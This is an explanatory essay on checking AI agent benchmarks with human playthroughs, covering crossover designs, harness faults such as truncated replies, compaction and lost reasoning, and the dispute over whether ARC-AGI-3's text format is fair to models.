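A learning program had less trouble than the human players with the missing pictures. Dubey and colleagues trained it on a simpler version of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to its results. But it needed nearly twice as many steps when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the kind of neural network it used. The program began with no knowledge of keys or ladders, so it did not depend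 on recognizing them. Current language models have read about both, so they may be closer to the human players in this respect.

Experience with a game doesn't always help a player. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, and found it extremely hard even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. People can also miss what an interface offers because they are sure they already understand it. In a separate small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across prizes hidden in the empty space.

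The second experiment tested people on a language model's most basic task, predicting the next token. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, often a word or part of one. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, a 2022 study from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people guess tokens in passages from the web. After each guess, the experiment's website showed the correct token, and the player guessed the next one.

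Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player. Practice did little to improve people's accuracy. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they were right between 26% and 32% of the time.

A tiny model did better than the people, so the passages contained enough information for a higher score. Anyone who had tested only people might have concluded that nobody could guess more than a third of the tokens.

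Players could not enter some tokens on the website, such as a new line, and these were the right answer to 6.3% of the questions. Shlegeris and colleagues left those questions out. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the human figure only to about 27%, so this fault can't explain the gap.

The odd way words are split into tokens is a more plausible explanation. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers looked only at tokens that were whole words. They couldn't tell whether this was because people had struggled with word fragments or because the selection also removed rare names, which models know better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that the original result may partly reflect models' greater general knowledge. A person in a playthrough could also fail because they lack knowledge the model has, even if the interface works.

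In a follow-up, 54 people saw two tokens and chose one of 11 percentages for how likely the first was to be the real one. They did worse than GPT-2 small, another tiny model. But some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the researchers think the result partly reflects how bad people are at putting numbers on their confidence. Players had to both judge the tokens and express their confidence as a percentage, so we can't tell from the score which skill they lacked.

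### The crossover: both interfaces, same people

When people fail through the agent's interface and the tester can't tell why from the log, the tester can have the same people play through an ordinary interface as well. For the house game, that would be the game's own window, with pictures and menus. This is called a crossover design. Because the same people use both interfaces, a difference between the two results can't come from one group being more skilled.

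Two things can spoil it. People get better with practice, so whichever interface comes second has an advantage. They also remember the solution, so nobody can usefully enter the same cellar twice. The tester needs two tasks of similar difficulty and has to balance both the order of the interfaces and the pairing of tasks with interfaces. With 12 players, three would follow each row:

| Players | First session | Second session |
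|---|---|---|
| 3 | House A, ordinary window | House B, agent's interface |
| 3 | House B, ordinary window | House A, agent's interface |
| 3 | House A, agent's interface | House B, ordinary window |
| 3 | House B, agent's interface | House A, ordinary window |

If practice helps equally in both directions, it adds the same amount to both interfaces' results and cancels out. Any slight extra difficulty in House B also cancels out.

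The tester then sorts the players by their pair of results:

| Ordinary window | Agent's interface | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | The set-up permits success |
| Success | Failure | Something in the agent's interface, either a fault or a format people can't read |
| Failure | Failure | The task is too hard for this player, or the environment or scorer is broken |
| Failure | Success | Luck, practice, or a fault in the ordinary window |

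Suppose three players succeed in both the ordinary window and the agent's interface, two fail in both, seven succeed only in the ordinary window, and none succeed only in the agent's interface. The five players with matching results provide no evidence about the difference between the interfaces, so only the other seven count in the comparison. If the interface made no difference, each of those seven would have been equally likely to fail in either one, and the chance of all seven failing in the same one would be 2 in 128, or about 1.6%.

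Practice may not help equally in both directions, though. Someone who starts with the pictures learns that notices are worth reading and that doors can have number locks, and uses this knowledge in the text version. Someone who starts with the raw text may learn less. The tester can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, six in each interface, before anyone had practised. The comparison is weaker with so few people, but if it gives the opposite result to the combined data, the tester shouldn't trust the combined result.

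Some tasks don't allow a crossover. Dubey and colleagues let each person play only once, because all their versions had the same layout and a second game would have tested memory. They used 120 people per version instead, enough for differences in skill to average out. A tester with six volunteers can't rely on averaging and needs a second task.

A crossover also can't distinguish a fault in the agent's interface from a format people can't read, because in both cases people succeed in the ordinary window and fail in the agent's interface. To tell them apart, the tester can add a third version that keeps the agent's commands and all the information in its messages but makes the messages easier for people to read, for example by replacing a list of coordinates with a map. If people succeed with this version, the original messages contained the information they needed, but in a form they couldn't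 read, as may happen when someone plays ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games from raw data. If they still fail, missing information or a broken command is the more likely cause, and the tester can check the log for either.

The extra sessions take a lot of time on long tasks. Two five-hour shifts at a vending machine for each of 12 people would total 120 hours. It is usually enough to have people play only the disputed part, such as ordering goods and getting them into the machine, through each interface. If the first person to try the agent's interface gets past the point where the model failed, the tester can skip the crossover, because there is no human failure to explain.

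## Harness faults that a human player never meets

When a person gets past the point where the model failed, the obvious conclusion is that the software works there and the model is weak. But some of that software runs only when a model is playing. In the simplified loop, the model call was a single line, `reply = model(messages)`. For a real model, that line covers several steps, most of them on the provider's servers:

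```
function model(messages):
    images = shrink_if_too_large(messages)
    prompt = apply_template(messages, images, tool_descriptions)
    text   = generate(prompt, settings, length_limit)
    return extract_tool_call(text)
```

A human stand-in replaces the whole function. The person reads the messages before any of these steps run, and the typed reply goes straight back to the harness, so even the strictest entry point leaves the steps untested. The memory code, by contrast, can run during a human session, but its faults do little harm to someone who remembers the game.

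### Replies cut off before the command

Every request to a model limits the reply's length in tokens. Models usually reason first and give the command last, so a reply that hits the limit is cut off before the command is complete.

In July 2026, qingze was building a harness for Pokémon FireRed, about 800 lines of code that send the model a screenshot and its own notes and accept button presses. In an early run, a 1,024-token limit cut the model off mid-reasoning 32 times. Each of those replies lost its command, though qingze still paid for the full request. The later version allows 8,192 tokens. Because qingze doesn't give the length of the early run, we can't tell what share of its turns were lost.

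The damage from a cut-off reply depends on how the harness handles it. The published version discards any reply without a command and sends the same screenshot again, so a cut-off wastes only time and money. UK AISI's minimal loop ends the run when a reply contains no tool call, so a single cut-off could produce a score of zero.

A human player doesn't reach the 1,024-token limit, because they reason silently and type only short commands such as "up, up, A". The stand-in would pass on even a long reply whole, because the limit is an instruction to the provider. Instead of making people write out their thoughts to test the limit, the tester can check the log. Providers usually return the reason each reply ended, so the tester can count the replies that ended at the limit.

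That count can miss some cases. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared companies that host open models and found that some returned empty or cut-off replies before reaching the limit, while others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The tester should also look for replies that stop mid-sentence or contain no command.

### Compaction that helps one model and hurts another

In EBR-bench, the card-game benchmark, a model's history fills up and is compacted several times in each playthrough. The model can keep specific facts across compactions only through its notes. In August 2026 Epoch AI compared two thresholds for triggering compaction. The lower was 250,000 tokens, and the higher was about 90% of the model's context window, usually 880,000 tokens for GPT models and around 950,000 for the others.

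| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold, in percentage points | Roughly, in objectives out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Early compaction loses details sooner, while late compaction leaves the model working with hundreds of thousands of tokens of old card text. The old text may have hurt GPT-5.5's performance more, and the lost details may have hurt Fable 5's more. The scores fit that explanation but don't establish it, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

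Two weeks earlier, Epoch AI had raised the threshold for every model, which by these figures lowered GPT-5.5's score by nearly three objectives. It then ran each model at both thresholds and reported the better result. This helps models with unusual needs, but it slightly inflates the scores, since the better of two noisy averages tends to be too high. Since September 22, all models have run at 250,000 tokens except the Claude Fable series, which keeps the higher threshold.

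A human run could not have revealed this effect. The people in Epoch AI's study relied on their own memory, so moving the compaction threshold would have changed nothing for them. Even a player who saw only the shortened history would produce one result per setting, and that result couldn't predict that GPT-5.5 would gain and Fable 5 would lose. The models also used their own providers' compaction services, which produce summaries a human player wouldn't write. Finding the effect requires running the same model at both thresholds.

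Generality Labs, the outside auditor, suggested warning the agents before compaction, timing it to natural breaks in the game, and using one method for every model. Epoch AI declined because it considers coping with compaction an important ability in long tasks and wants to test models with the compaction they would have in ordinary use. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark about learning on the job, but a low score may be partly due to a poor summary rather than poor play.

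### "All movement directions fail"

The FireRed harness has two kinds of memory. Every 20 turns the model writes a short summary, and the harness deletes everything else in the history, including the screenshots. The model also keeps separate notes, which appear in every prompt until it overwrites them.

In one early run, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes. According to qingze, the model then relied on the note over the live screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze abandoned the run.

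This could be counted as a model weakness, since the harness returned exactly what the model had written, and the model could have tested the note by pressing an arrow button and looking at the next screenshot. But the memory design kept the model's conclusion and, within 20 turns, deleted the screenshots that led to it, so the model could no longer check whether it had been facing a wall or had a menu open.

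Afterwards qingze added a prompt rule to tell the model that its notes are past guesses and that it should test any note about being stuck by taking a concrete action. Claude Fable 5 later played well in this harness, but the rule was in place, so its run doesn't show that a stronger model would have escaped without it. Also, qingze doesn't report whether the rule would have gotten the small model unstuck.

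Probably the model made the mistake and the memory design made it last. A tester who needs a firmer answer can plant the same note in fresh runs of a small model and a strong one, with and without the rule. If the strong model walks away every time and the small one never does, the model is the problem. If both get stuck without the rule and recover with it, the design is mostly at fault. A human player who found the note would press an arrow button within a minute whichever explanation was right.

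### Reasoning deleted between turns

Many models write private reasoning before each command. They can see it on the next turn only if the harness or the provider puts it back into the prompt. In the house game, a model might reason that the notice in the hall is incomplete and that it should check the kitchen wall for the code. If the harness keeps only the command "go kitchen", the model arrives with no record of why it went, whereas a person who typed the same command would remember the reason.

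The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) published scores for its model MiniMax-M2 with earlier reasoning kept and with it deleted:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |

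According to MiniMax, the problem came mainly from OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which many harnesses use and which had no way to send reasoning back. Anthropic's format allowed this, but many applications still left the reasoning out. Software repair may have suffered least because the edited files preserve much of the agent's progress.

The company made these measurements itself and published them in a post that also recommends its own service. A similar result from OpenAI makes them easier to believe. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games when the harness discarded its reasoning and oldest history, and 38.3% when the harness kept its reasoning and had compaction turned on.

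This fault can also start partway through a session. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn. Claude seemed "forgetful and repetitive" in those sessions until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. An automated test that never paused for an hour would not have triggered the bug. A human player who took a longer break might have, but would still have remembered their plans.

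### Clicks aimed at a smaller picture

Besides blurring small print, shrinking a screenshot changes the coordinates of everything in it. Suppose a button is at (1920, 1080) on a large display and the provider shrinks the image to a third of its width and height. The button is now at (640, 360) in the image, and the model replies with those coordinates. If the harness doesn't convert them back, it clicks on the wrong part of the screen.

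*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) reports this problem with the commercial models it tested. In one case GPT-5 clicked at (662, 541), but the target was a box from (1774, 1586) to (2113, 1618). Multiplying both coordinates by about 2.95 puts the click inside the box. Jahin and Parvez attribute the error to the image being shrunk to 1,024 pixels on its long side. However, correcting for that shrinkage would mean multiplying by 3.75, which puts the click outside the box, so the exact size of the shrunken image is unclear.

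To fix this without guessing, the harness shrinks each screenshot to at most 1,500 pixels before sending it, records the scaling factor and uses it to convert the model's coordinates back to the original scale. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in professional software, 1,297 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1,581 answers needed this conversion, as did about 1,500 of GPT-5's.

According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels is within the size limit for Opus 4.7 but too large for the Claude 4.6 models, so the service shrinks it before passing it to them. The same harness can therefore place clicks correctly for Opus 4.7 but wrongly for a 4.6 model.

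A person who clicks on the screenshot in a browser avoids the problem, because the web page works out the coordinates. A tester can expose it by giving the person the shrunken image, having them type the coordinates they read off it, and sending those numbers on unchanged. If every click lands off target in the same direction, the harness isn't converting the coordinates to the original screenshot's scale. Drawing the model's logged clicks on the original screenshots, as Anthropic recommends, is usually quicker and needs no human player.

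### Templates and parsers below the model call

Before a model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one text, with markers that show who is speaking and where each tool call begins. The *chat template* defines this format. A model learns one format in training and may behave oddly if the text uses another.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes such a failure with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. vLLM is open-source software for running models on one's own servers. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the September 2025 version of the model produced only 218 through vLLM. There were three faults:

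- **The prompt lacked the marker that opens the model's turn.** vLLM passed on only the options that the template openly declared, and this one was undeclared. The model often continued the text instead of starting a reply.
- **Empty messages became stray code.** Where an earlier message had no text, the prompt contained `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`.
- **The parser was too strict about labels.** It expected a label such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser raised an error and discarded an otherwise valid call.

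After repairs, valid calls rose to 971 according to the post's text, or 1,007 according to its table. More than 300 calls still failed, some because the model called tools that weren't available for that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this as the model generates its output, but vLLM had no such safeguard.

A person taking the model's place at the model call would have missed all three faults. They know it is their turn because they see an empty text box, and they never see the finished prompt. Even if shown it, they would probably overlook the stray brackets. The vLLM post's author, an outside contributor to the project, found the first fault by building the complete prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level function that skipped vLLM's own formatting. Most of the failures disappeared, so the formatting had to be the cause.

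A similar problem may explain why Kimi K2.6 came last of 17 entries on the leaderboard in *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), which tested coding agents on everyday programming work. Kimi K2.6 scored 28.1 points out of 100, and the next lowest score was 45.1. In 20 of 21 reviews of its tool use, an AI judge reported that tool arguments had arrived in a form the harness couldn't read, usually inside an extra layer of JSON. Podivilov and colleagues blame OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers.

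They may be right, but the reviews leave room for doubt. In 20 of the 21, some tools worked once the arguments arrived without the extra layer, so the model could evidently use them, but this doesn't show whether the model or the service added the layer. In 15 reviews, the agent kept sending almost the same arguments after error messages had named the missing fields, and sometimes it added more layers. That looks more like a model error than a service fault. Running K2.6 through Moonshot's own service would help to show which it was.

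Even a sound format can suit one model better than another. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded with 66% of its file edits in the researchers' own harness and 93% in Claude Code. Podivilov and colleagues suspect that Haiku had learned Claude Code's tools in training. Claude Opus 4.7 did better in the researchers' harness, with 100% compared with 92% in Claude Code. A programmer could learn either editing tool in a few minutes, so a human run would show no difference. It also doesn't matter to people whether a prompt puts a picture before or after its instructions, but Anthropic found that Claude clicks more accurately when the text comes first.

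### Errors and settings at the provider

A human player never gets an error for sending too many requests. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For this comparison, it counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, which it doesn't normally do. Such errors cut some providers' scores substantially, especially for GLM-4.6. A few other replies took longer than the ten-minute limit.

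Those failures leave an error in the log, but a wrong setting may not. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service through OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason never reached Bedrock, and the model did equally well at all three reasoning levels. Each answer would have looked normal, and only the comparison between levels suggested a fault.

Decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks each token, can cause similar trouble. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model came from people using the wrong settings. Moonshot's service now enforces the correct ones and checks that each request includes the model's earlier reasoning. The company also publishes tests that compare other providers with its own service. Before blaming a model, a tester can check the provider by running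 a few tasks with known scores through it.

The AgentLens results suggest that the provider serving a model can change its score by several points. In the same harness, GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 points over five runs on the researchers' own servers and scored 60.6 in its entry served through OpenRouter. The five runs varied by only about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The OpenRouter version lost points only in the AI judge's ratings, and it passed more of the objective checks, 80.6% against 72.5%.

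### What people repair without noticing

People can also get past a fault without realizing it. Suppose the harness prints "Exits: [object Object]" because a programmer forgot to convert a list into text. A person ignores it, tries north and finds the hall. Good models can also make sense of a lot of garbled text, so the fault may be harmless to them, but the person's success doesn't show that.

A stricter set-up can remove some of these advantages:

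| What the person does | Stricter set-up | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up or remembers deleted history | Delete it from their screen when the agent's is deleted, and ban private notes | Whatever they remember |
| Keeps a plan in mind between turns | Change players every turn, and pass on only what the agent would see | Little, but this is practical only for a few turns |
| Repairs garbled messages | Show the literal text, and have the player record each guess before acting | Repairs they make without noticing |
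| Reads a screen at a glance | Show the agent's reduced image, or its text version, and require typed coordinates | Human eyesight |
| Avoids reply limits, templates and provider errors | None worth the trouble | All of it; check the log or rerun the model |

Deleting a human player's visible history won't make them forget something memorable like a brass key, but it is more likely to deprive them of dull details such as an account number or a supplier's email address, which people look up rather than memorize. If the player then can't place an order because the address is gone, the agent may have had the same problem.

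When a harness like qingze's asks for a summary, a human stand-in passes the request to the player, who then writes it. The session therefore tests the player's summary, which may include the fact that the agent's summary left out. In a relay or a takeover, the tester should give the new player the agent's own summary from the failed run.

Garbled text is the hardest fault to control for, because fluent readers correct it automatically. Players who are asked to record their guesses can record only the ones they notice. A script that compares the game's raw output with the observation at every step will also find the garbled text that players corrected without noticing.

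## Whether the same interface is a fair interface

Suppose the tester has confirmed that the messages arrive intact, the memory works and every valid command goes through. Someone who dislikes the result can still call the comparison unfair, because an interface that suits one player may handicap another. People who argue about this often mean different things by "fair".

### Four meanings of fairness

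In this invented puzzle, the left and right halves of a blue figure should mirror each other, but one square is missing. The player has to select the missing square.

```
⬛⬛🟦⬛🟦⬛⬛
⬛🟦🟦🟦🟦🟦⬛
🟦🟦⬛🟦⬛🟦🟦
🟦🟦🟦🟦🟦🟦🟦
⬛🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛🟦
```

Most people will find the gap within seconds. A harness might send a model the same grid as rows of numbers, with 0 for black and 3 for blue:

```
[[0,0,3,0,3,0,0],[0,3,3,3,3,3,0],[3,3,0,3,0,3,3],
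 [3,3,3,3,3,3,3],[0,3,0,0,0,0,0],[3,0,0,0,0,0,3]]
```

The missing square is the sixth in the fifth row. A person with a mouse clicks on it, while the model has to write its coordinates, x = 5 and y = 4 if the count starts at zero. A person given only the numbers would have to line up the rows and compare each one with its mirror image.

Someone who calls a test fair may mean any of four things:

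- **The same information.** Whatever one player could work out from their version, the other could in principle work out from theirs. Here a program can turn squares into numbers and back without losing anything.
- **The same format.** Both players receive the same characters or the same picture, and give commands in the same way.
- **A format suited to each player.** Each gets the version they handle best, even if the versions look nothing alike.
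- **The format in use.** The model gets what it will get in its real job.

| Standard | Person sees squares, model gets numbers | Both get numbers | Both see squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same format | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suited to each player | Only if the model reads numbers well | Not for the person | Only if the model sees pictures well |
| Format in use, for a model that will read data files | Yes | Yes | No |

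None of the three arrangements meets every standard, so a tester has to decide which ones matter for the claim at stake.

### Coloured squares and text in ARC-AGI-3

The best-known dispute of this kind is about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based puzzle games, each with at least six levels. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

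The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes each frame as a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. People saw the colours on a screen, but according to OpenAI, models received only a text version of each frame. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* sets out how models must reply.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Coloured squares | 4,096 cell values as text |
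| Commands | Buttons and keyboard | The name of an action, or JSON |
| Selecting a cell | Click on it | Write its x and y, each from 0 to 63 |
| Rules and goal | Not given | Not given |
| Available actions | Listed | Listed |
| Earlier turns | Their own memory | The recent part of the text history |

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* claims that "Humans and AI received identical information." This is true of a single frame, since the text and the picture describe the same cells.

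It is doubtful that the same interface is fair over a whole game. OpenAI found that the official harness, as of July 2026, discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. If the harness sends every frame whole and each cell takes at least one character, the history can hold at most 42 frames, but one level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions. People had no scratchpad, but they would normally remember what a button did on an earlier level, whereas a model could lose both the frame that showed it and its own note about it.

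### How people did

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco, without telling them that the games had anything to do with AI. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The technical report gives the number of participants as 486, while the later post on the human data gives it as 458.

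ARC Prize lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, and 145 of them (42%) ended with every level complete. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. So when ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person would.

Some players probably failed because they were impatient. Across all the candidate games, the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, far short of the limit, and $5 gave players little reason to persist when they could move on to another game. But ARC Prize didn't count attempts of 30 actions or fewer, which excludes people who gave up almost immediately.

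The models' scores measure something else. For each level a model completes, the scorer compares its number of actions with a human baseline, now the median among the people who completed that level:

```
level score = (human actions / model actions)²
```

A model that completes a level in twice the baseline number of actions gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A model that finished only the first of six levels in every game, using three times the baseline number of actions, would score about 0.5%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

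The "100%" in the launch comparison therefore measures whether anyone can finish a game, while the "below 1%" measures how efficiently a model plays it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester, scored the same way as the models, got 48% on the public games. The gap is still huge, but about half the advertised size.

The way ARC Prize chose the games also matters for the argument about format. When many testers got stuck at the same point, its staff watched the replays and revised the game. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that too many users were unsure which actions were valid, and that ARC Prize changed the interface to show them. These are good uses of human playthroughs, but they also produce a collection of games that people find clear as coloured squares, because ARC Prize repaired or dropped the games that people found unclear. If the testers had seen the games as numbers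 instead, the collection might have been different.

### The objection that people would fail too

Critics objected that people were helped by their eyesight and would also score close to zero if given the raw text.

The same argument had come up over ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, which show a few example grids and ask for one more. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) argues that most people could not solve those puzzles from the JSON text, though clever programmers probably could with enough time. They would have to recognize the format, notice that the numbers form grids, print the grids with a program, find the pattern and write an algorithm to reproduce it. The printing step matters here because it turns the numbers back into something like a picture.

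ARC Prize gives several answers. The first is that people and models receive the same information, which is mostly true but does not answer an objection about format. The second is that the test is meant to show how a system copes with a problem nobody prepared it for, and ARC Prize argues in its report that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding". After OpenAI published higher scores with its own settings, ARC Prize responded, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. This response concerns comparisons between models and does not address the comparison with people.

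The fourth answer is an experiment, and it deserves a closer look.

### What 97.1% and 0% show about format

ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on all 25 public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and process its record of the game. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with this one. On bp35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

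*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that neither frame perception nor the format limits frontier models, since a model with the right strategy can solve such a game through the existing format. It also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

The 97.1% result on tr87 shows that the text contained enough information to play the game well and that the model could send valid commands. For this game, the result works like a successful control, with a model instead of a human as the player.

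The jump from zero to 97.1% doesn't show that the format was harmless. A model with Python can have a program find every blue cell, list the connected shapes and report what moved, so it no longer has to pick these facts out of 4,096 numbers by reading. But the harness gave the model access to its full history at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether the obstacle had been memory or reading the numbers unaided.

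The model's zero on bp35 also has more than one possible cause. The game was hard for people, but not from the start, since at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of its nine levels. The model may have had more trouble interpreting this game's frames, or it may have failed to work out the rules.

The second conclusion has a more basic problem. According to the report, both games were new to the researchers, and tr87 is not among the three they worked on. The harness therefore transferred to one unseen game and not to the other. The two scores don't compare a known game with an unfamiliar one, though The Decoder's summary that custom scaffolding helps "on known tasks" could suggest that they do.

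The Duke team's agent has a self-reported average of 50.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Even if it scored 100% on the three games used in development, it must have averaged at least 43% on the other 22. If the listed agent is the one ARC Prize tested, its success carried over to unseen games quite often.

### Near-perfect scores and the games behind them

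Within months, several teams reported scores near 100%. Readers can't interpret these scores without knowing which games the system played, because anyone can study the 25 public games before building a harness. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 Semi-Private games and reserves another 55 for its competition. It also released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean.

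*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, reports the result that bears most directly on format. Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games without any screenshots. The harness wrote each frame to a text file and added it to a log. The model could search the files, run commands and write scripts, then save a list of actions for the harness to carry out. It wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

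The number of games suggests that Strands Agents' 99.95% comes from the public set. Strands Agents compares it with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from the Semi-Private games, so the difference isn't all due to the harness. ARC Prize has made conflicting statements about which set is harder. Its April report calls the public games materially easier, while its current testing policy calls them harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the Semi-Private ones (13.3% against 7.8%), which fits the April report.

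The choice of games matters less for the narrower question of whether a model can play from text. Unless the developers built in solutions, the run shows that the text was sufficient for a strong model with ordinary programming tools. But such tools don't guarantee success. In May, ARC Prize listed a run in which the general agent OpenClaw, with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% on the public games.

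Other systems have done well on games their builders could not see. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026 with a score of 72.56%. In June, ARC Prize (2026) had described the group's leading entry as a small open model that plays by writing Python, much like the Duke harness. If the final entry worked the same way, its score is strong evidence that such harnesses also help on unfamiliar games.

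Since September, ARC Prize has used two harnesses for its official results on commercial models. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's reasoning between turns and uses the provider's own compaction.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
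| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably this harness) |

The first row gives the best Semi-Private result in each harness and comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The next two rows and Fable 5.2's Standard score come from Faisal. The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness, but its scores for the other models match their adapter runs. As of early December, Fable 5.2 leads in the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

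With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning level, including "none". In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The likely reason for the gap is that the two harnesses manage memory differently. ARC Prize also found that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

None of this shows what went wrong at launch. A strong model's success with text doesn't tell us whether the text format hindered a weaker one. Opus 4.6 may have failed because of the format, the lost history, poor reasoning or some combination.

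### Ability and the conditions for showing it

The psychologist Chaz Firestone had made a more general form of the critics' argument in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Competence is what a system knows or can do, while performance is what it does under particular conditions. Performance can fall short for reasons that have little to do with competence. For example, someone who knows a language well may lose track of a long sentence because their memory is limited. Firestone argues that researchers have often neglected this distinction when comparing people with machines, and he calls for "species-fair" comparisons.

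In one of his examples, some image-recognition programs confidently label meaningless patterns as everyday objects. This seemingly inhuman mistake comes partly from a restriction on the programs, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer that the picture is a meaningless pattern. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such pictures and asked them to pick the machine's label, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would explain.

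Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits them. A human playthrough control does the second. Critics of ARC-AGI-3 are asking for the third when they say that models should get pictures, better memory or tools.

ARC Prize takes an opposing view, though it was not responding to Firestone. It holds that if the aim is to measure general intelligence, coping with an inconvenient format is part of the ability, and a model that needs a special harness has failed at something that matters. This argument has some force, because a person given rows of numbers and a computer might well think of printing them in colour, and a very capable model should think of something similar.

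But the argument has to apply to people as well as models. ARC Prize gave people a format that suits human eyes, so its human results aren't evidence that general intelligence copes with awkward formats. It also leaves code tools off for models by default, which removes the most obvious way for a model to adapt.

Firestone's distinction can be misused, because someone defending a model can blame any failure on the test conditions. An evaluator can test that explanation by identifying the suspected limit, removing it and seeing whether the score rises. OpenAI did this for memory when it restored GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction. The claim that text held the launch models back needs the same kind of test.

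### The trial with raw data

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which people played ARC-AGI-3 from the raw data, so both sides have been guessing about the result. Such a trial would cost a few thousand dollars.

A tester could compare three groups of people who can program and have never seen the games. The first group plays with coloured squares and buttons. The second reads the text that a model gets and types action names and coordinates, as the model does. The third gets the same text and a Python interpreter. All three get the same limit on actions and enough time that no one fails just from reading slowly.

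The experiment should use games that most people finish in picture form, so that failures with text stand out. On r11l, cd82, sc25 and tu93, 37 of the 49 recorded plays succeeded. With 20 first attempts per group, 15 successes with pictures against 5 with text would be a clear result. If the format made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about once in 260 such experiments.

| Squares | Text | Text and Python | What it would mean |
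|---|---|---|---|
| Most finish | Most finish | Most finish | The critics are wrong about people, or at least about programmers |
| Most finish | Few finish | Most finish | The text is sufficient, but people have to convert it first |
| Most finish | Few finish | Few finish | People's success with squares says little about how usable the text is |
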